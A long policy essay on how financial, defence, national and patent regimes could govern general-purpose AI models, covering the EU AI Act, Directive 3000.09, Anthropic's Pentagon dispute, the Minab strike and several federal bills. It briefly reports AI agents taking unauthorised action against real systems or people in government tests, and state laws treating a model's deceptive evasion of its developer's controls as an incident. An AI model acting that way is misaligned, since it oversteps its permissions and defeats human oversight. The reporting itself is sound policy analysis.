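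Model-risk management is little help here, because the dangerous model belongs to the attacker. A bank that used no AI would face the same threat. The FSB released twelve sound practices in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop them to address frontier models, though some would help firms respond.

According to the FSB (2026), Bailey therefore called on financial firms to strengthen their recovery plans and the resilience of their critical suppliers, and on authorities to support the safe release of models. Bank supervisors can do a lot about the first request, such as making a bank rehearse a week without its main systems. But they have no general power over when a developer releases a model or what safeguards it includes.

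### When supervisors need the developer

Financial regulators can supervise general-purpose models well when the harm shows up in a bank's own records. Examiners can see the applications, the decisions and the unpaid loans, and they can make the bank change its process whatever model it uses.

Financial supervision works poorly when the developer holds the facts regulators need, and few countries require developers to produce them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a leading developer in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Elsewhere, binding duties fell mostly on organisations further down the supply chain, including supervised firms such as banks.

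Supervisors could close much of this gap without access to a model's weights. Advance notice of updates, reports of serious failures and the developer's own test results would let banks repeat their checks at the right time. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand some of this information, but it may not share enough with bank supervisors. Supervisors could find out themselves how many banks depend on each model by requiring every bank's inventory to name the underlying model and version. Banks already keep these inventories, but only a supervisor can compare them across banks.

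## What governs general-purpose models in defence?

Armies that use general-purpose models are subject to the law of armed conflict, their own ministries' rules and the terms they agree with developers. The EU's AI Act does not cover purely military uses, and neither does the first international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike banks, armies usually have no outside supervisor who can read their records and order changes.

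### Why European law leaves out defence

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. The Act's preamble explains that the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU has little power to legislate on it. The treaty provides for a common defence policy, but national governments control it, mostly by unanimous vote, and the European Parliament has little say. The preamble adds that international law is a more appropriate framework for AI that armies use in connection with lethal force.

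The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention excludes national defence because the organisation's 1949 statute keeps defence outside its remit. Countries also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights law.

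Both exclusions mainly reflect who has the power to make law, so they are poor evidence that horizontal rules could not work for military AI.

### A model with civilian and military customers

An exclusion based on use is simple to apply to a missile's guidance software but harder to apply to a general-purpose model that a developer sells to European hospitals and, through a defence contractor, to an army. The developer has put the model on the EU market, so it must meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. If the contractor builds an application that sorts intelligence reports and sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply to it. If the contractor also sells the application to police forces, the Act covers the product but still not the army's use of it. If the army lends its copy to the police for a summit meeting, whoever uses it there must make sure that it complies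 with the Act.

The army benefits from some of the civilian rules, because the developer's tests may reveal flaws before anyone uses the model. But civilian users may not learn about flaws the army finds. If the army discovers that the model tends to drop the word "not" from long reports, the Act does not require it to tell the developer or the EU's AI Office, and secrecy rules may forbid it from doing so. A hospital could then go on using the model without knowing about the flaw.

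The exclusion also refers to AI systems, not models, so it is not entirely clear whether the model chapter would apply to a separate version trained solely for armed forces. A government that bought such a version would almost certainly argue that national security put it outside the EU's authority.

### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker used to plan it. Commanders may aim only at military targets, must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These use-level rules cover a target list from a language model just as they cover one from a human analyst, but they do not address how a developer trained or tested the model.

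States mostly enforce this law against their own forces, through military discipline and courts martial. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not members. A commander who honestly and reasonably relied on wrong information has usually not committed a crime, and software that presents wrong information convincingly could make that defence easier.

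Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to review whether using it would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The state's own lawyers carry out the review, usually in secret, and no international body checks their work.

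General-purpose models fit this procedure badly. A reviewer needs to know how soldiers will normally use a system, which is the military equivalent of its intended purpose, but the same assistant might both draft supply requests and rank targets. Lawyers can also argue that software that only recommends targets is not a means of warfare, in which case the review might never happen.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

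The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has published its own rules. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers both weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

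Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon whose algorithms, missions or targets change substantially may need both approvals again, so replacing the model inside an approved weapon could restart the process. But the Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, according to the specialist news site Breaking Defense (2023). A Pentagon official told the site that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

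Its limits matter more for general-purpose models. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems do not need the senior approvals, and the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or "systems that are not weapon systems". Software that reads intelligence and suggests targets will often fall into that last group because it does not fire anything. It could therefore influence thousands of strikes without the approvals that a new autonomous drone would need.

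*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. That would close the gap but create a new dispute over what counts as part of the system, because maps, translation tools and spreadsheets also contribute to strikes. An article in Just Security, a legal journal, argues for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul and says that people routinely confuse the existing categories.

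The directive also adopts the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. Medical device law is based on the same assumption that uses are defined in advance. The department can meet this requirement for one application of a general-purpose model, but hardly for a model that it gives to every office for any task.

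The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due by 3 September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could put American troops and allies at risk, particularly if it shortened testing. The military has its own reasons to want careful reviews, since weapons that fail can kill the soldiers who use them.

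Congress may limit the department's freedom to rewrite the rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. Systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill does not specify what would count as appropriate human judgment.

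### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty that most others want. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that they have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. Their group of experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

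Much of the disagreement is about how much control people must keep. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO's wording leaves more to the commander and the circumstances than the states' phrase, which suggests a minimum that every attack must meet. But even a strict treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would probably not cover a model that only advises a person choosing targets.

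### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers can set their own limits through usage policies, the conditions they attach to their models. These policies are easy to change. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. The policies are also hard to enforce. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer, but it may see little of what happens on a classified network. A developer that has published the weights can do almost nothing to enforce its terms. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese military described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms then prohibited military use.

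Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its July 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which was worth up to $200 million. The limits barred the military from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed both limits, and that the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures unprecedented against a prominent American technology company.

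The main measure was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down.

Anthropic's contract was stricter than American policy on fully autonomous weapons, a use the company wanted to rule out. Directive 3000.09 allows these weapons once officials have approved them, so "any lawful use" could include one that ran on Claude.

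Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering further review.

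Katsas's concern resembles that of a bank or device maker whose supplier can change a model without asking, though an army could lose far more from a sudden change. The department could have dealt with much of the risk by buying another model. The designation also restricted contractors, who might otherwise have left Claude inside a system that the military relied on. The two cases were about whether the department could lawfully make the designation, and they did not settle whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

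NSPM-11 would make such limits much harder for any company to enforce. Under the memorandum, national security agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Many people see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations. The memorandum also requires agencies to obey the law and protect civil liberties, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the commitment to civil liberties as lip service.

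### Maven and the school in Minab

During this dispute, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff find and manage targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

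A rate of a thousand strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds, indicates how much checking the staff would have had to do. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, since planners may have prepared many of them long before. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that commanders use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

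On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than a hundred children. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the US military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

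The explanation of what went wrong is less certain because it comes from officials who spoke to journalists about an unpublished review. Bloomberg reported in September that these officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. It counted at least 123 children killed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, repeats Bloomberg's report under a headline that overstates it. The officials named AI as one of several causes, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

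Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody has shown publicly whether Claude recommended the school as a target.

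If the officials are right, testing the model before release would probably not have prevented the strike, because a model cannot correct an outdated record unless someone gives it newer information and has it compare the two. The failure would lie in how the military maintained its data and checked its targets, which the law of armed conflict already covers. Directive 3000.09 would have added little, because a missile fired at a target that a person approved is not an autonomous weapon. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer called the strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

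Amodei's answer also shows how little a developer may know. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is of little use when a military customer keeps those incidents secret.

### Secrecy and outside review

| Instrument | Who enforces it | What they can do | Main weakness for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Mostly each state, against its own forces | Discipline or prosecute people | Usually acts after the harm, and an honest mistake is rarely a crime |
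| Weapons review | The state's own lawyers | Block or restrict a weapon | May not cover software that only gives advice |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials | Refuse approval | Does not cover systems that are not weapons |
| Procurement contract | The government and the supplier, through the courts | End the contract or seek damages | The government can insist on its own terms |
| Usage policy | The developer | Withdraw the model | The developer may not see how the military uses it |
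| UN talks | Nobody so far | Agree on a treaty, if no state objects | Concern autonomous weapons, not advice to commanders |

Governments have serious reasons for keeping control of military AI. If the Pentagon published Maven's error rates, an enemy could learn which disguises it fails to detect. Military law also depends on a chain of command in which an identifiable officer answers for each attack, and NSPM-11 keeps commanders responsible for AI at every level. A company that could switch off a model during a battle would have power over the operation without answering to voters or to military law. Many people who share Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons might still not want its executives to have that power.

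Critics reply that command responsibility means little if nobody outside the chain of command can find out what happened. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons. The department wrote the directive, grants the approvals under it and can waive them. Contracts are no substitute, because the parties can agree to remove a limit that protects people outside the contract. The Minab investigation supports the critics, because nearly nine months after the strike the public still had only leaked information.

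The need for secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing test results than against showing them to outsiders with security clearance. Congressional committees already handle secret intelligence and could examine target records and incident reports if the Senate's draft became law. Judges have had a smaller role. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it stood to lose business, but families in Minab have almost no prospect of suing, since American law largely bars claims against the government over combat abroad.

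## How do the United States, Britain, China and smaller states divide the work?

Most governments already have officials who oversee hospitals, banks and broadcasters, but few have an authority whose main job is AI. The most detailed evidence on how they divide the work comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions but not the United States or China.

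### A count of rules in twenty jurisdictions

The sample includes France, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. The researchers chose the countries partly for regional spread and partly because they could read the languages, so the results may not hold elsewhere. In June and July 2026 they searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites for laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, and documents that dealt with risks specific to these models, such as help with building biological weapons. They excluded defence, court judgments and companies' voluntary promises.

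The researchers then looked for four kinds of measure: duties to assess large-scale risks; tests and audits; prohibitions and ways of detecting breaches; and duties to report serious incidents. They normally recorded each section of a document that contained any of these as one "provision".

Of the 101 documents found, 25 govern a single sector, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Both shares are about a quarter, so sector documents contain about as many provisions on average as general ones. All 25 come from just ten jurisdictions, including Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore. Financial services account for 21 of the 97 provisions, online services for 17 and health for 8.

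A quarter probably understates how much of the work sector regulators do. A medical device law that never mentions AI would normally be left out of the count, even if officials used it to keep a dangerous chatbot off the market. The counts also depend on layout, because a rule split into six short sections produces more records than the same rule in one long section.

The counts also don't measure what effect any of these documents has. The researchers recorded what each document requires, but not whether anyone complies or whether officials have the staff to check. Only 85 of the 382 provisions are in binding law, but even that figure is an uncertain guide to behaviour. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order. In Chile, an expert said chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended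 it.

All five financial documents in the study are guidance, but the study codes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable because a bank that ignores its supervisor is likely to be challenged at the next inspection. Supervisors have influence only over the firms they supervise, however. Only four of the 97 sector provisions call for an evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

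### How smaller states mix the two designs

South Korea comes closest to the EU's design. Its Framework Act of 2025 applies to AI in general, and a decree under it identifies the most powerful models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The Korean threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state-of-the-art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's.

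Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about how far the Korean act goes. They state in their summary that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they list an article of the Korean act as a second binding rule that applies to developers. Either way, the act has a large gap because it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's financial supervisor has asked financial firms to report AI incidents that could spread through the financial system, but its guidelines are voluntary and cover no other industry.

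Brazil has the opposite arrangement. Its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, while the council that governs its courts has issued binding rules for AI in the judiciary. The rules cover all four kinds of measure and require courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Taiwan also has binding laws for particular sectors and only guidance on AI in general. Singapore publishes detailed methods for testing language models but does not require developers to use them.

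These differences seem to depend as much on who already had power as on any theory of regulation. The Brazilian council could act quickly because it already governs the courts. Nobody in Brazil had similar authority over model developers, so rules for them had to wait for the legislature.

### China's separate rules and shared registry

When the Carnegie Endowment studied China in early 2023, the country had separate rules for two applications of AI, and each included a requirement that would not have made sense in the other. The rule on recommendation algorithms, including those that set prices or assign work, prohibited companies from overloading delivery drivers. The rule on deep synthesis required companies to get people's consent before altering their faces or voices.

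However, both rules used the same algorithm registry. Developers had to file information about matters such as their training data and security risks, which gave officials one database for several sets of rules. The Carnegie analysts thought China could extend the registry to more applications, asking either the same questions of everyone or different ones for each use.

China extended its registry to generative AI services when interim measures took effect in August 2023. Seven agencies issued the measures, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to tools that a company develops for internal use. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file with the registry. A company that builds an application on a model that has already completed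 this process can follow a simpler local procedure, so officials don't have to re-examine the model for every product. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

The 2023 measures cover general-purpose chatbots, so China's rules are now less tied to particular applications than when the Carnegie analysts described them. The analysts had suggested that the separate rules might become building blocks for a general law, as earlier internet rules did for China's Cybersecurity Law. China amended that law to mention AI, effective January 2026, but the new article mostly sets broad goals, such as supporting research and monitoring risks.

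Other countries could copy the registry without copying its purposes. The agency that runs it also controls online speech, and the recommendation rules told companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The Carnegie analysts noted that some requirements were so vague that officials could use them to demand almost any change. A democracy's model registry would need narrower questions and a right of appeal. To help regulators find flaws shared by several products, it would also need to record failures after release.

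### Britain's existing regulators and common principles

Britain asks existing regulators to apply five principles that the government published in 2023: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. The principles give regulators no new powers, so the medical device regulator can apply them to a diagnostic tool, and the Financial Conduct Authority to a lender, only under the laws each already enforces.

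The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Two years later it had not done so. Schwab and colleagues found 44 provisions in 16 British documents at the end of July 2026, but only 12 were binding. Those 12 were in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them placed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

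At the model level, Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten rounds of tests, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But the institute tests only models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot require a developer to change a model.

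This leaves a gap in enforcement. If the institute found that a model often invented drug doses, the medical regulator could act against devices built on it, but not against the model or a chatbot with no medical purpose. The institute would have to persuade the developer to fix the model itself.

### American states and the argument over preemption

In the United States, the agencies for medicine, finance and defence work mostly under laws older than general-purpose AI. States have written much of the law that applies to the models themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it is a safety incident under both laws if a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

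Federal officials long opposed such laws for fear that regulation would slow AI development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress could settle the matter through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported.

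The draft would have had the federal government regulate the development of AI and left states to regulate its use. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that state laws on companion chatbots would have survived, while three state laws on frontier developers might not. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that preemption made it harmful overall. His objection has some force, because states that lost their own laws would have depended on a federal agency that did not yet exist.

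In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It set heavier duties for larger developers, and its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor.

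### Three federal proposals

By December there were three serious proposals for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. On 2 December three House members, one of them a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

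All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the leading proposals six months earlier would have suspended state laws on AI development.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who evaluates models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
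| **Condition for release** | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model both before the developer used it internally and before its public release. The regulator could limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), violations would bring civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger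 protections.

Each proposal would make some duties horizontal, because the developer would owe them however customers used the model. Most decisions about uses would presumably stay with the bodies that make them now. The FDA would still judge the finished medical device, bank examiners would still ask how a lender checks its income figures, and states could still regulate companion chatbots. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would overlap with these bodies' work, since someone harmed by an agent that a hospital or bank had set up might have a claim against the developer.

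Leaving state laws in place protects people if the federal rules turn out to be weak. But a developer could then satisfy the Commerce Department and still face different definitions and forms in California and New York, the patchwork the original FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid. That burden would fall mainly on a few rich companies. It would be harder to justify if states extended similar duties to small firms that adapt other companies' models.

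Congress would also have to decide who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier blueprint that relied on private assessors and noted that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. But the quality of a required test would depend on the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

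The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If developers released models at Anthropic's 2026 pace, they might replace them several times before the standards applied.

### What the White House wants

President Trump's administration has moved towards central oversight without clearly supporting a new statutory regulator. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was unusually good at cyberattacks. Before then, officials had dismissed national security concerns and mainly tried to override state laws. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial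 Intelligence*, 2026).

The reviews now look much less voluntary, given the blocked releases that Americans for Responsible Innovation reported. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. (The initials presumably stand for "super intelligence".)

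The administration therefore already does part of a central regulator's job. A statute would make the arrangement more durable and could give developers the published rules they now lack. It would also limit the White House's freedom to change the terms, which may be one reason a president would prefer executive orders. Trump could veto any of the three bills, since they protect state laws, which his administration earlier tried to override.

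### Overlapping reports, gaps and scarce staff

Suppose an update makes a general-purpose model more likely to drop the word "not" when it summarises documents. A hospital's summariser might wrongly list a patient as allergic to a drug, or a bank's tool might record that a borrower repaid a loan when she did not. If one of the federal proposals became law, the developer might have to report the flaw to the Commerce Department, California and the EU's AI Office. A device maker might report a resulting injury to the FDA, and the bank might mention its errors to an examiner. One flaw could produce five reports under different definitions and deadlines, and officials might not see that they had the same cause.

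Schwab and colleagues found that, across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, every reporting duty covers what a single organisation itself controls, and no public body is responsible for combining the reports. Financial regulation offers a partial model, because some rules on operational resilience require firms to combine their incidents to look for common causes. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in the AI documents.

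Several countries use older reporting systems for AI incidents, such as those for data breaches, cyberattacks or money laundering. India, for instance, requires organisations to report certain AI-assisted attacks to its cyber-emergency team within six hours. Reusing older systems is quick to set up, but a failure that leaks no data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may fall outside all of them and go unreported. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI.

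A common form could remove much of the duplication. If every report named the underlying model and its version, one office could sort reports from hospitals, banks and developers and send each regulator the ones it needed. The office would need legal permission to share confidential information, but no power over any of those fields.

Regulating general-purpose AI requires people who understand the models, but governments tend to put them in bodies that cannot act on their findings. Of the 144 public bodies in the study, 31 were created for AI. Only four of those have enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill, and none of the four is a safety institute. Sector regulators often have the powers but not the specialists. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2023 that regulators without technical and financial resources would be outmatched by the businesses they supervise.

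Regulators could use scarce staff better if a central team tested each major model once and shared the results. The FDA could then concentrate on how a device uses the model, and bank supervisors on how a lender does. Each regulator would still need a few people who could tell whether the central tests were relevant to its field. The central team would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and under the SAFE AI Act its evaluators would work inside the companies most likely to hire them away.

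## Why does patent law keep one statute for all technologies?

Most of the AI rules described so far are only a few years old, but the main American patent statute dates from 1952. With some exceptions, it gives the inventor of a drug, a microchip or a computer program the same rights on the same conditions. These industries want different things from the statute, and *Courts and the Patent System* (Burk and Lemley, 2009) describes five years of debate in Congress in which they could not agree on a single principle of reform. Drug and biotechnology companies wanted to make it harder to attack a patent by accusing its owner of misconduct at the patent office, which information technology companies opposed. The technology companies wanted limits on damages and on court orders against infringers, which the drug and biotechnology companies opposed.

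### What each industry needs from a patent

A patent matters most when an invention is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Burk and Lemley (2003), in *Policy Levers in Patent Law*, suggest comparing the two costs. Developing a new drug can take a decade or more and hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because a company may try hundreds of compounds before it finds a promising one. A generic manufacturer can rely on that company's trials and mainly has to show regulators that its version is equivalent to the original. Without patents or similar protection, the first company would therefore struggle to recover its money.

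Software is usually much cheaper to develop. In many markets in 2003, a company could still hire programmers to write a new application for less than $1 million. A rival that wrote its own version would save some of that, but not a huge amount, and copyright already stopped it from copying the code. Programs also improve in small steps, and companies replace them every few years. A twenty-year patent can therefore let the owner of an early idea demand payment for several generations of other people's improvements.

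Chips have something in common with both. A new generation of microprocessors could cost more than $4 billion, including the factory, but an imitator would have to build a factory too. Each chip may also use hundreds of inventions patented by dozens of companies. Established manufacturers therefore collect patents largely for defence, and license them to one another so that they can all keep selling chips. These exchanges don't work with a patent owner that sells no products, because such an owner doesn't need licences in return.

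The Congressional Research Service's *Tailoring the Patent System for Specific Industries* notes that a handful of patents often cover a drug, whereas RPX, a company that manages patent risks for other firms, estimated that more than 250,000 active patents were relevant to smartphones. RPX has a commercial reason to estimate high, and a phone does not infringe every relevant patent, but even one per cent of that figure would be 2,500 patents, far more than a handful.

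Drug companies have since moved away from relying on only a few patents per drug. AbbVie obtained more than a hundred American patents connected with one arthritis drug, Humira. A statute that assumed the earlier practice would now be out of date.

### Why not write a law for each industry?

Burk and Lemley's 2003 argument starts from the observation that the patent statute hardly mentions particular technologies, but the courts had come to apply it very differently to biotechnology and software. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a specialist court, has heard nearly all American patent appeals since 1982. In biotechnology, it allowed patents even when earlier research had laid out a clear plan for making the invention, but it required inventors to disclose a great deal. In software, it required very little disclosure, but its reasoning implied that many modest improvements were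 too obvious to patent.

Burk and Lemley think Congress should not write a separate patent law for each industry, even though industries differ and the law already treats them differently. Their first reason is that legislators don't know enough. Economists can identify facts that ought to matter, such as the cost of development, but the right answer often depends on the particular invention.

Separate laws would also be harder to administer. Congress would need one each for chemistry, chips, telecommunications and other fields. Trial judges, who already see few patent cases, would have to learn them all. Courts would decide fewer cases under each law, so companies would wait longer to find out what it meant.

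Technology categories would cause boundary disputes. A system for delivering a drug into the body might count as a medical device, a pharmaceutical or biotechnology. Patents from the late 1990s fell into an average of 1.49 fields, up from 1.37 in the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service adds that lawyers can sometimes draft a patent to fit a favoured category. Technology also changes faster than statutes, as Congress found with a 1984 law on chip designs that almost nobody has used.

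Burk and Lemley worried most about lobbying. Under a single statute, a drug company that asks for stronger patents meets opposition from phone makers, because the change would apply to them too. If drugs had their own statute, phone makers would have no reason to object, though generic manufacturers and health insurers still would.

Congress has still made some exceptions, such as extending certain drug patents to make up for time lost waiting for approval and protecting doctors from lawsuits over patented medical procedures. Burk and Lemley count these exceptions among the most confusing parts of the statute, and note that drug companies have used the provisions on generic competition to make illegal deals with rivals. Such deals are good evidence that special rules invite abuse, but they don't show that Congress should have ignored the years a drug spends in trials.

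Courts have some of the same weaknesses as legislatures. A judge who applies a special rule to biotechnology must still decide what biotechnology is. Burk and Lemley reply that the judge can work from the facts of an actual dispute, most of which the parties would pay to establish anyway. Federal judges also hold office for life, which makes them harder to lobby than members of Congress.

### How the obviousness test varies by industry

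Burk and Lemley would keep the single statute and have judges adjust its effects through "policy levers," flexible standards that let courts reach different results in different industries. They identify ten existing levers. With some, courts openly apply a special rule to one field. For example, they require the inventor of a new chemical to show a specific practical use, while in other fields the patent office has accepted uses as minor as thumb-wrestling. With others, courts apply the same test to everyone, but the results tend to differ by industry.

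The obviousness test shows how judges can adapt one statute to different technologies. Nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Judges imagine a chemist of ordinary skill in one case and a programmer in another, so the same wording sets a different test in each field. They use the same imaginary person to decide how much a patent must disclose, because the patent has to teach someone with that level of skill how to make and use the invention.

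If a court believes that results in a field are hard to predict, even a small advance will look impressive, so the court will uphold many patents. But it will also assume that readers need a lot of help to reproduce each invention, so it will limit each patent to what the inventor described in detail. If the court considers a field predictable, it will uphold fewer patents but let each one cover more.

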